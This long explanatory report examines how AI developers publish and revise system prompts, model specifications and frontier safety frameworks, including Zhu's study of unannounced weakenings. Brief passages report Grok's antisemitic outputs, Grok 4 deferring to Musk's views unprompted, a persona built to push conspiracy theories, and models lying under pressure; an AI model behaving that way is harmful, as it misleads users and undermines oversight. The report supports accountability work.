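The commit that deleted the line is weak evidence about the cause, because a company in a hurry would probably delete its most provocative public instruction whether or not that instruction was responsible. xAI's own statement is better evidence about its internal controls, and it reflects poorly on them. In May, somebody bypassed the review of prompt changes. In July, if xAI is right, a software update changed Grok's instructions without anyone editing the prompt, so a review of prompt edits alone would not have caught it.

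GitHub's listing of xAI's repositories in September 2026 showed that xAI had last updated its prompts repository on 18 November 2025, although it had updated its coding agent's repository that September. It had also released new models in the meantime, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026* (2026). xAI is much more likely to have stopped updating the public copy than to have left every prompt unchanged for ten months. The absence of new commits is therefore no longer useful evidence that Grok's instructions have stayed the same.

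### Running old prompts again

While the history was current, the New York Times used it to test how xAI's changes to the prompt had affected Grok's politics, in an article titled "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image". The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through its API, the service for programmers, with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. WBUR (2025) described the study as covering thousands of answers, so the reporters presumably asked each question many times. Repetition matters because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs.

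Asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when it ran with the prompt of 16 May. With the prompt of 6 July, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral.

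If the reporters used one model throughout, they varied only the prompt, so any consistent difference between the sets of answers must come from the prompt. A difference between Grok's actual posts from May and July could also come from the users' questions or from the model, which xAI changed from Grok 3 to Grok 4 on 9 July.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what users saw at the time. The model behind the API may have been newer than the one that answered in May, and might have reacted differently to the same words. The bot on X also reads the conversation it is joining, which survey questions do not reproduce. Most importantly, the reporters could run only the prompts they had. The published prompt for 8 July did not contain the three lines that xAI blamed, so rerunning it would not show their effect. Anyone could now test those lines by adding them from xAI's statement.

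The leftward movement also shows the risk of judging a prompt by its text alone. Few readers would have predicted from the words "politically incorrect" that a third of the answers would move left.

### Anthropic's prompt archive

Anthropic has published its prompts for longer than xAI did. Its archive covers the Claude apps from Claude 3 onwards, beginning in July 2024, and gives the full text and date of each version. Anthropic used to keep all the prompts on one page, but by September 2026 it had given each model its own page. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the prompt from 15 October 2025 and a revised one from 18 January 2026. Anthropic did not announce a new model name for the revision, so the archive may be the easiest place to learn of it.

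Comparing two long prompts by eye is slow. In April 2026 Willison had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, turn the archive into a Git history. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes the better version that replaced it in September. His software checks for new prompts every day, copies them into a file for each model and each family of models, and commits every version under the date Anthropic gives. Readers can then see a diff between any two neighbouring versions. An OpenAI model summarises the changes, because Willison did not trust Claude to summarise instructions that might be influencing it.

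Willison's Git reconstruction makes Anthropic's record much easier to read, but no more reliable. The early dates still come from Anthropic, and if the company quietly edited an old prompt before Willison first copied it, the Git history contains only the edited text.

Anthropic made several safety-related changes to Claude's system prompt between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.7, released in April. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that Anthropic had greatly expanded the section on child safety. Once Claude refuses a request on those grounds, it must treat the rest of the conversation with "extreme caution". Under a new passage, Claude should not give specific numbers or step-by-step plans for diet or exercise to users who show signs of disordered eating, even to encourage healthier goals. Anthropic also told the model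 not to press users to stay when they want to end a conversation, and allowed it to decline to give one-word answers on contested issues.

These additions are good evidence that someone at Anthropic was thinking about particular harms. They are weaker evidence of how serious the problems were, since a developer may add an instruction after an incident, after a test or as a precaution.

Deletions are harder to interpret, because an instruction may disappear when training has made it unnecessary and return with a different model. Opus 4.7's prompt no longer stated that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that the new model did not need this sentence because its training data was more recent. The prompt also lost an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which Willison presumes was because the new model no longer overused them. Some months later,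 Anthropic added the same instruction to Fable's prompt when it moved from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

An instruction missing from a published prompt may have been moved elsewhere, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has changed. Fable 5's prompt told Claude that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, using a tool called end_conversation. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention the tool. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model gave detailed rules for using it and said they came from one of several blocks of text that the app adds to the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but it would be odd for Fable 5.1 to invent rules for a tool it had never been told about.

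A more worrying deletion involves instructions that Anthropic had used to discourage emotional dependence on Claude. According to the automated summary, Fable 5.1's prompt no longer has explicit rules against thanking users for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking. Again, an outsider cannot tell from the diff whether Anthropic relaxed the policy, moved the text to an unpublished block or trained the behaviour into the model.

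Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, another of its agents. It also leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use in the chat app, though Willison got a list of 23 tools by asking the model. These omissions are serious because agents can change files and run programs, and the missing text probably includes the instructions about when they should stop and ask.

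Other companies' prompts have become public less systematically. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for its personas, including one told to convince users of conspiracy theories. In April 2026, Willison cited the base instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but that same month he described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that published the prompts for its chat products.

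### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

A system prompt governs one product, and a developer can replace it in minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents, the Model Spec and the constitution respectively, that describe how their models should behave in general. Anthropic uses its constitution in training.

OpenAI has the better version history. It keeps the source text of the Model Spec on GitHub, along with every version released since the second, dated 12 February 2025. It also keeps dated versions on a website, so readers can still open the text of 27 October 2025. OpenAI said it would not write a blog post for each update, but it lists the main changes in release notes and a changelog. A copy of the repository's page from October 2025 shows only three commits. Each commit probably combined all the edits in a release, so readers can see how two versions differ but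 not the separate decisions behind the changes.

Most of OpenAI's announcements of these updates end by mentioning minor edits and clarifications. Readers can check whether the edits were minor by comparing the two versions.

Comparing versions of OpenAI's Model Spec shows how the role of its "chain of command" changed. This ranking determines whose instruction the model should follow when two conflict. In the original document, *Introducing the Model Spec*, following the chain of command was one rule in a list that also included obeying the law and withholding dangerous information. By February 2025 the ranking had become the framework for the whole document. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes it as having five levels. The top level, Platform, had the same authority as System, the level for system messages.

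On 12 September 2025 OpenAI renamed the Platform level of its Model Spec "Root" and placed it above System. The order became Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, where "Developer" means a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI said this clarified which parts of the document nothing in a conversation could override. On paper, even a system message could no longer cancel a root-level rule. If a forgotten line ended up in ChatGPT's system prompt, as xAI says happened with Grok, the model would still be supposed to follow the root-level rules.

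Six weeks later, in the October version, OpenAI used the new root level for a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Because the section is root-level, a customer who builds a companion app cannot instruct the model to ignore it. Someone who read only the October announcement might miss this, since the meaning of "root-level" depends on the September change.

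The dates of revisions to a published specification do not reliably show when the models changed. OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 Instant for people in distress on 3 October 2025, but did not add signs of delusions and mania to the Model Spec's mental health guidance until 27 October. The two changes are not identical, but at least some of the training in this area came before the revised guidance.

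Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023. On 21 January 2026 it replaced that document with Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is much longer and gives reasons for most of its guidance. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Anthropic had found that Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations.

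A diff is of little use after a rewrite this large because it marks almost every line as new. Readers have to rely on summaries, and two seem to disagree. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a shift from "rigid rules to principle-based reasoning". Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) describes the earlier versions as "softer guidelines", to which Anthropic has now added constraints on dangerous behaviour. Both descriptions are defensible, because the new constitution relies on judgement for most situations but also contains a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A table matching each old principle to its replacement would show this safety-relevant change better than a diff.

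The constitution's public history also has a gap. In late 2025, before Anthropic released the new text, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training. People were therefore using a model trained on a text that Anthropic had not yet published, which a reader could not tell from the official dates of May 2023 and January 2026.

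### From an instruction to behaviour

Sometimes a model follows a published instruction almost exactly. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, Claude recognises the video game character Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison made the same request and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. This is good evidence that the published text was in use, but much weaker evidence that Claude will recognise a character for which it has no example.

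Models can also behave in ways their prompts don't instruct. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, although its published prompt contained no instruction to do so. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own and should find out what its company or Musk thought. xAI added an instruction against this as a temporary measure, and wrote in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Outsiders could not tell from reading the new instruction how well it worked.

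Musk complained on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He had full access to the prompt and the model, and was describing the limits of what a prompt can correct.

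Behaviour can also change while the prompt stays the same. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for more transparency about those controls.

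Testing the model is the only way to learn whether an instruction works. OpenAI makes this easier by including a sample of test prompts for difficult situations in the Model Spec's repository. Each prompt is labelled with the passage it is meant to evaluate, so an outsider can run it on successive models and check whether the answer changes when the passage does.

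## Safety framework revisions and what their changelogs leave out

Google DeepMind's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2025 the company defined it as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 it changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Doubling the pace would clearly have met the old threshold, but whether it meets the new one is a matter of judgement. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that DeepMind announced it had "sharpened" its definitions of these capability levels.

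Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the definition no longer includes a number. But frameworks are long, so many readers will rely on whatever the developer publishes about the changes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could also compare versions. In February 2025 xAI had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that promise and said only that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications. DeepMind had named three councils that oversaw its decisions, but replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". It had also promised to update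 its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), but now said that it "may" do so.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process, or the reverse. Some of the old promises may also have been badly designed. They argue that without a changelog and reasons for the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is learning from experience or lowering its standards. They cite the third version of Anthropic's framework as an exception, because the company explained at length why it had dropped some commitments.

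### How Zhu measured silence

Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, developed a measure based on this kind of comparison. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and the developers' accounts of their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one numbered or dated version, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these in detail. Eight had a changelog or announcement, and the other four were by xAI, which had published no account of them. Anthropic had published redlines for five of the remaining seven.

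The unit of the study is a commitment, which Zhu defines as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. The twelve revisions yielded 710 of them. Zhu matched each commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one and gave it one of six outcomes:

- retained, with no material change
- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- relocated, meaning that it survives only in a companion document or a non-binding section
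- added, for a commitment with no counterpart in the old version

If a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened.

A change is material if it alters any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu ranked the wording of obligations from strongest to weakest as "will", "aim to", "may", and "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines what the commitment covers, but dropping one from a list of examples is not.

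Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change is announced if the account names the commitment, or a specific group that includes it, and gives the direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its group but omits the direction or substance. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but omits that reviews became less frequent. A change is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group.

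The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partial announcements as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, replacing a beta version from December 2023. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent:

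strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 ≈ 0.57

lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.24

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an appendix that lists twelve changes. Some entries are candid. In the tenth, for example, OpenAI says it is deprioritising safety drills and explains what it will do instead. But the list doesn't include the removal of the beta version's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Under the new version, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The list also omits a new footnote under which models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from a less capable model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

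The eleventh entry shows how hard the coding can be. In a new section on marginal risk, OpenAI allows itself, under several conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Zhu codes this as an announced weakening and cites the eleventh entry. But there OpenAI writes of "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system, and does not mention that it might require less of itself. On this wording alone, "partially announced" seems at least as accurate.

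OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not claim it was complete. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog."

### Results for six developers

| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
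| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
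| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

In their own accounts, developers describe about a third of the changes and give their direction, mention another third only vaguely, and omit the rest.

The figures do not support a ranking of developers. Microsoft's strict rate of 86% is based on only 21 changes, and its 95% confidence interval (65% to 95%) overlaps with OpenAI's (42% to 71%). Naver published only a summary page of its 2024 framework in English, so some additions that Zhu counted may already have been in its policy.

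Zhu also examined the direction of change, this time including xAI. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share is 70% without the changes that went both ways.

This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them brings the total to about 480 material changes and lowers the share that weaken, remove or relocate something to 48%. Meta's April 2026 revision alone added 57. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". Meta relaxed its rule for models that reach its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed that change openly. But Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also contains new numerical tests. One illustrative example requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions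 relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to get round its safeguards.

A tally of changes gives a change in meeting frequency the same weight as a change in the conditions for halting development. OpenAI's revision looks especially bad by this method, with 30 weakenings and 2 strengthenings, although OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements". The ailabwatch newsletter's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still judged the new version "clearly better", because its structure made more sense and it took more account of misaligned models inside the company, but also called it "totally inadequate". A revision can therefore weaken many promises and still improve the policy as a whole.

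Thresholds seem to be a particular weakness. Zhu found that developers repeatedly dropped numbers from thresholds when rewriting them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

### xAI's revisions

xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing a changelog, announcement or redline. (The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).) Zhu's measure compares changes with an account, so xAI has no silent revision rate. A league table based on the rate would leave out the developer that told its readers least.

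The largest of these revisions took effect on 30 June 2026 and made 44 material changes: 24 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 10 additions. The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI said it planned to add more thresholds, but its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) removed both existing ones. The company now promises to decide whether each risk is "acceptable", with a margin of security.

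The MASK condition was lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half of cases and still pass, but an outsider could have run the test and checked the result. Outsiders can't check whether a risk is "acceptable" unless xAI explains how it decides.

Other parts of xAI's framework became stricter. In December 2025, xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests as its protection against cyberattacks, because it considered its models less capable than a human professional. By June 2026, it described leading models as able to give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences. It also added state-sponsored attackers to the threats its security must address. A reader would have had to compare two long documents to find any of this, including the changes that reflect well on xAI.

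xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 1, 34, 9 and 44 material changes, so readers can infer almost nothing about how much xAI changed from the lack of an account. About 65% of its changes to existing commitments were weakenings, a smaller share than at Anthropic (88%) or OpenAI (94%), which both published accounts.

### New text under an old label

Developers sometimes revise a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced with a different text at the same address or under the same label. Eight of the replacements made no material change. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and OpenAI changed some punctuation. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations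 that had helped it identify dangerous topics in biology.

The ninth replacement was more serious. In March 2025 Meta changed the text of its framework but kept the version number, 1.1. An unofficial copy of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* preserves the original scope, which covered Meta's most advanced models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the best existing ones. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best existing ones.

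Meta's other material change was to its rule against releasing high-risk models. The rule had applied to models that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", and now applied to models that gave such help towards "a threat scenario". This changes what Meta's evaluators have to look for, but whether it makes the rule stricter depends on how Meta defines the two terms. Both wordings appeared in version 1.1 of the framework, so two people could quote that version accurately and still disagree about what it required.

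Anthropic has published a changelog covering four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document written partly to meet legal requirements. But it withdrew the first three versions from the site that hosts them, so readers cannot check the changelog against the old texts.

Neither practice affects the silent revision rate of 64%, because that rate covers only revisions that have a new label and whose texts are still available. It therefore excludes some of the changes that are hardest to discover.

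### What silence is worth as evidence

The counts for the eight revisions with an account can help a reader judge whether to suspect that an unmentioned change is a weakening. They give a likelihood ratio for each code, which is the share of weakenings (including removals and relocations) that received the code divided by the share of strengthenings that did. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent, meaning that the developer did not mention them.

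| | Weakenings | Strengthenings | Odds of a weakening | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes to existing commitments | 187 | 54 | 3.5 to 1 | |
| Announced | 57 | 26 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Partially announced | 69 | 12 | 5.8 to 1 | 1.66 |
| Silent | 61 | 16 | 3.8 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Silent or partially announced (strict) | 130 | 28 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.34 |

For strict silence the calculation is:

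(130 ÷ 187) ÷ (28 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.695 ÷ 0.519 ≈ 1.34

Most changes are weakenings, so a reader who does not know whether a change was announced should put the chance that it is a weakening at 78%. Learning that the change was strictly silent raises this only to 82%. Zhu reports an odds ratio of 2.12, which makes the effect look larger because it compares silent changes with announced ones instead of with all changes.

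Complete silence is even weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.10. Zhu found no statistically significant difference between weakenings and strengthenings on the lenient reading. Almost all of the asymmetry comes from partial announcements, 85% of which are for weakenings.

Partial announcements are also the more useful clue in practice, because they are visible in the changelog itself. When a developer writes that it is "adjusting" something without saying how, it is worth checking the framework. A reader can find a change that the changelog omits entirely only by comparing the two versions of the framework, which also shows the direction of the change.

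The asymmetry also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, whose 23 weakenings were all strictly silent, compared with 6 of its 17 strengthenings. For the other five developers combined, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were strictly silent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.10. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons involve very few cases. OpenAI's revision, for example, had only two strengthenings, one of them silent.

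### Redlines, lists and narratives

Zhu expected the type of account to make a large difference. The strict rate was 61% for developers that published a list of changes and 70% for those that published a narrative. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu relabelled three of the eight revisions as narratives in all 56 possible ways, and 13% of these produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The evidence is too weak to show that lists are better than narratives.

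Longer accounts did not clearly help either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and a rate of 48%. This is probably because Anthropic used much of its space to explain its reasons. A good explanation of why a company changed its approach can still leave out most of the commitments that changed.

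Zhu puts more emphasis on the number of separate items in an account. Rates tended to fall as the number of items rose, with a rank correlation of -0.58, where -1 would mean that more items always went with a lower rate. With only eight revisions, this could easily be chance. Microsoft and DeepMind (for version 3.1) each published six items, yet they had the highest and lowest rates in the study. The correlation also shrinks to -0.13 after dividing the number of items by the number of material changes, which is arguably the fairer test because a larger revision needs a longer list.

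A redline avoids the problem of selection because it marks every change to the text, so Zhu gives it a silent revision rate of zero by definition. Anthropic, the only developer in the study to publish redlines, did so for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

To test the assumption, Zhu traced one redlined revision of Anthropic's framework, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic had also described the revision in a changelog and on a version history page, but someone who read only those would have missed one change and learned of another but not its direction.

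The count of zero silent changes is still somewhat generous, because a redline shows the old and new words but does not identify which edits are material or whether they strengthen or weaken a promise. This redline marks 15 edits, of which nine produced the five material changes and six were editorial. Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes anywhere, so those two would have counted as silent if Zhu had required a redline to make the direction explicit, as the strict reading requires of a changelog.

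A careful reader can find every change in a redline, but a good list is more useful to a busy reader because it identifies the changes that matter. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, and accepts a redline as one way to meet that duty.

### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, and other runs of Claude models served as checks. No second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which develops Claude, made 165 of the 392 changes in the main results. Its combined strict rate of 62% is close to the average, so there is no obvious sign that the models favoured it.

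Two of these models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, at 0.94 and 1.00. They agreed less on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent, at 0.59 and 0.60, which is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about the line between announced and partially announced, which is where the asymmetry between weakenings and strengthenings arises.

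The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the rows on which the models disagreed, mainly because Zhu recoded many silent changes as partially announced. The published confidence interval, 26% to 35%, does not reflect this uncertainty in the coding. The strict rate is more reliable. It treats both codes as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%.

The rates also depend on the unit counted. If sections are counted, and a section is treated as announced when any of its changes was announced, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu did not apply the measure to any other kind of document, so the rates don't show whether AI developers disclose their revisions less fully than, say, banks or hospitals.

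These problems affect the exact percentages more than the main finding, which is that readers cannot rely on these accounts to learn of most changes. Only very large coding errors would overturn that finding. Zhu has published the texts and the codes, so anyone can check a particular case, and the examples from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind do not depend on a statistical test.

### Specialised attention or a flattering display

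Zhu considers two explanations for the pattern, both from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term Diane Vaughan used in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. No one in a specialised organisation sees everything it does. The people who write a changelog therefore record the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and overlook many of the individual promises that also changed.

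The other explanation is decoupling, a gap between what an organisation displays to outsiders and what it does. A company that wants to look responsible will describe the safeguards it has added and say less about the ones it has loosened. Zhu argues that specialised attention explains why a third of the changes are only partially announced but not why weakenings are more often silent, which decoupling does explain. Zhu does not infer any intent to hide the changes, and suggests that the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

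Specialised attention can explain more of the asymmetry than Zhu allows. Strengthening a commitment usually takes work, so somebody at the company knows about it and wants it in the changelog, but an editor can weaken a commitment by accident when shortening a paragraph. DeepMind once listed four sources of information that its monitoring would draw on, and later wrote only "post-market monitoring". An editor may have cut the list for length without thinking of it as a promise.

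New commitments are also hard to reconcile with the decoupling explanation. A company concerned with its image should advertise them, yet 62% of additions were strictly silent. Meta did not clearly identify 42 of its 57 additions in its account of the changes, although these additions were the best support for its claim to have become more rigorous.

DeepMind's revisions fit decoupling better, since the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions when it had made at least one of them vaguer. But the person who wrote the announcement may have been thinking of other definitions that did become more precise. Early drafts of the changelogs would be much better evidence than the published versions. If staff had listed the weakenings and someone later removed them, that would point to concern for appearances. If the weakenings were never listed, the writers probably had not noticed them.

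## Disputes over what a revision shows

People who compare the same two versions of a safety framework can disagree about what changed and why. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has caused several such disputes. The company published the first version in September 2023 and built it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. It placed its models at ASL-2. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

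### The promise to define ASL-4

At first, Anthropic (2023) defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Specifically, it promised to define the evaluations for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. That way, rules would always exist for the next model without the company having to guess at every later level in advance.

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned this promise. The current policy did not define ASL-4, and Anthropic's version history page did not flag the removal. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to an October 2024 revision.

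Obsolete later clarified that a redline linked from the version history page did discuss the change. In the changelog at the back of version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic announced the new promise on the version history page without mentioning the old one, so "quietly" was a fair description of the web page but not of the policy document.

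One critic repeated the charge online and added that Anthropic had told almost nobody. Someone at Anthropic replied that the policy did specify thresholds for ASL-4, and the critic apologised and withdrew the claim. The critic had trusted the article and looked for ASL-4 in the policy's table of contents, where it didn't appear, partly because Anthropic had changed its vocabulary. Since October 2024 it had used "ASL" for groups of safeguards and named its thresholds after the risks. The relevant threshold for weapons was CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Although the critic had overlooked the renamed thresholds, Anthropic had given up the original commitment, so the charge of a retreat was partly right.

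Anthropic's reply also contained an error. It listed CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the ASL-4 thresholds. But AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. AI R&D-5 was the threshold that required ASL-4 security.

The critic also dated the change to March 2025, as the version 2.1 changelog suggests. But the spokesperson was right to point to October 2024, because the 2023 wording is already missing from version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). In that version, Anthropic promised only to add thresholds for ASL-4 and to test any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it.

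| Part of ASL-4 | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 2.1, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Due before training an ASL-3 model | Due before deploying an ASL-3 model | Defined |
| Tests for warning signs | Due before training an ASL-3 model | No promise to fix them in advance | Old promise expressly given up |
| Safeguards | Due by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3 | No general deadline | Due before training or deploying a model that needs them |

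In the version 2.0 changelog, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed its commitment to specify ASL-4 evaluations. In the closest entry, it wrote that it no longer relied on "prespecified evaluations", from which a careful reader might have guessed the change. Anthropic first acknowledged the removal explicitly five and a half months later, in the changelog for the next version. In version 2.0 it had promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", but the changelog in that document covers only "the most notable changes".

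The remaining disagreement is whether defining a threshold amounts to defining a level. After publication, Anthropic told Obsolete that its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy still lacked. In Anthropic's favour, the company had tested Opus 4 against the higher thresholds before release and published the results.

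But in a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic explained that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures. By that definition, a threshold without safeguards is only part of a level. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic was still planning to describe the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic never clearly defined those safeguards before it dropped the term in 2026. Anthropic had therefore kept the narrower promise of October 2024, but not all of the original one.

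### The security change before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The only change it announced was to a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights.

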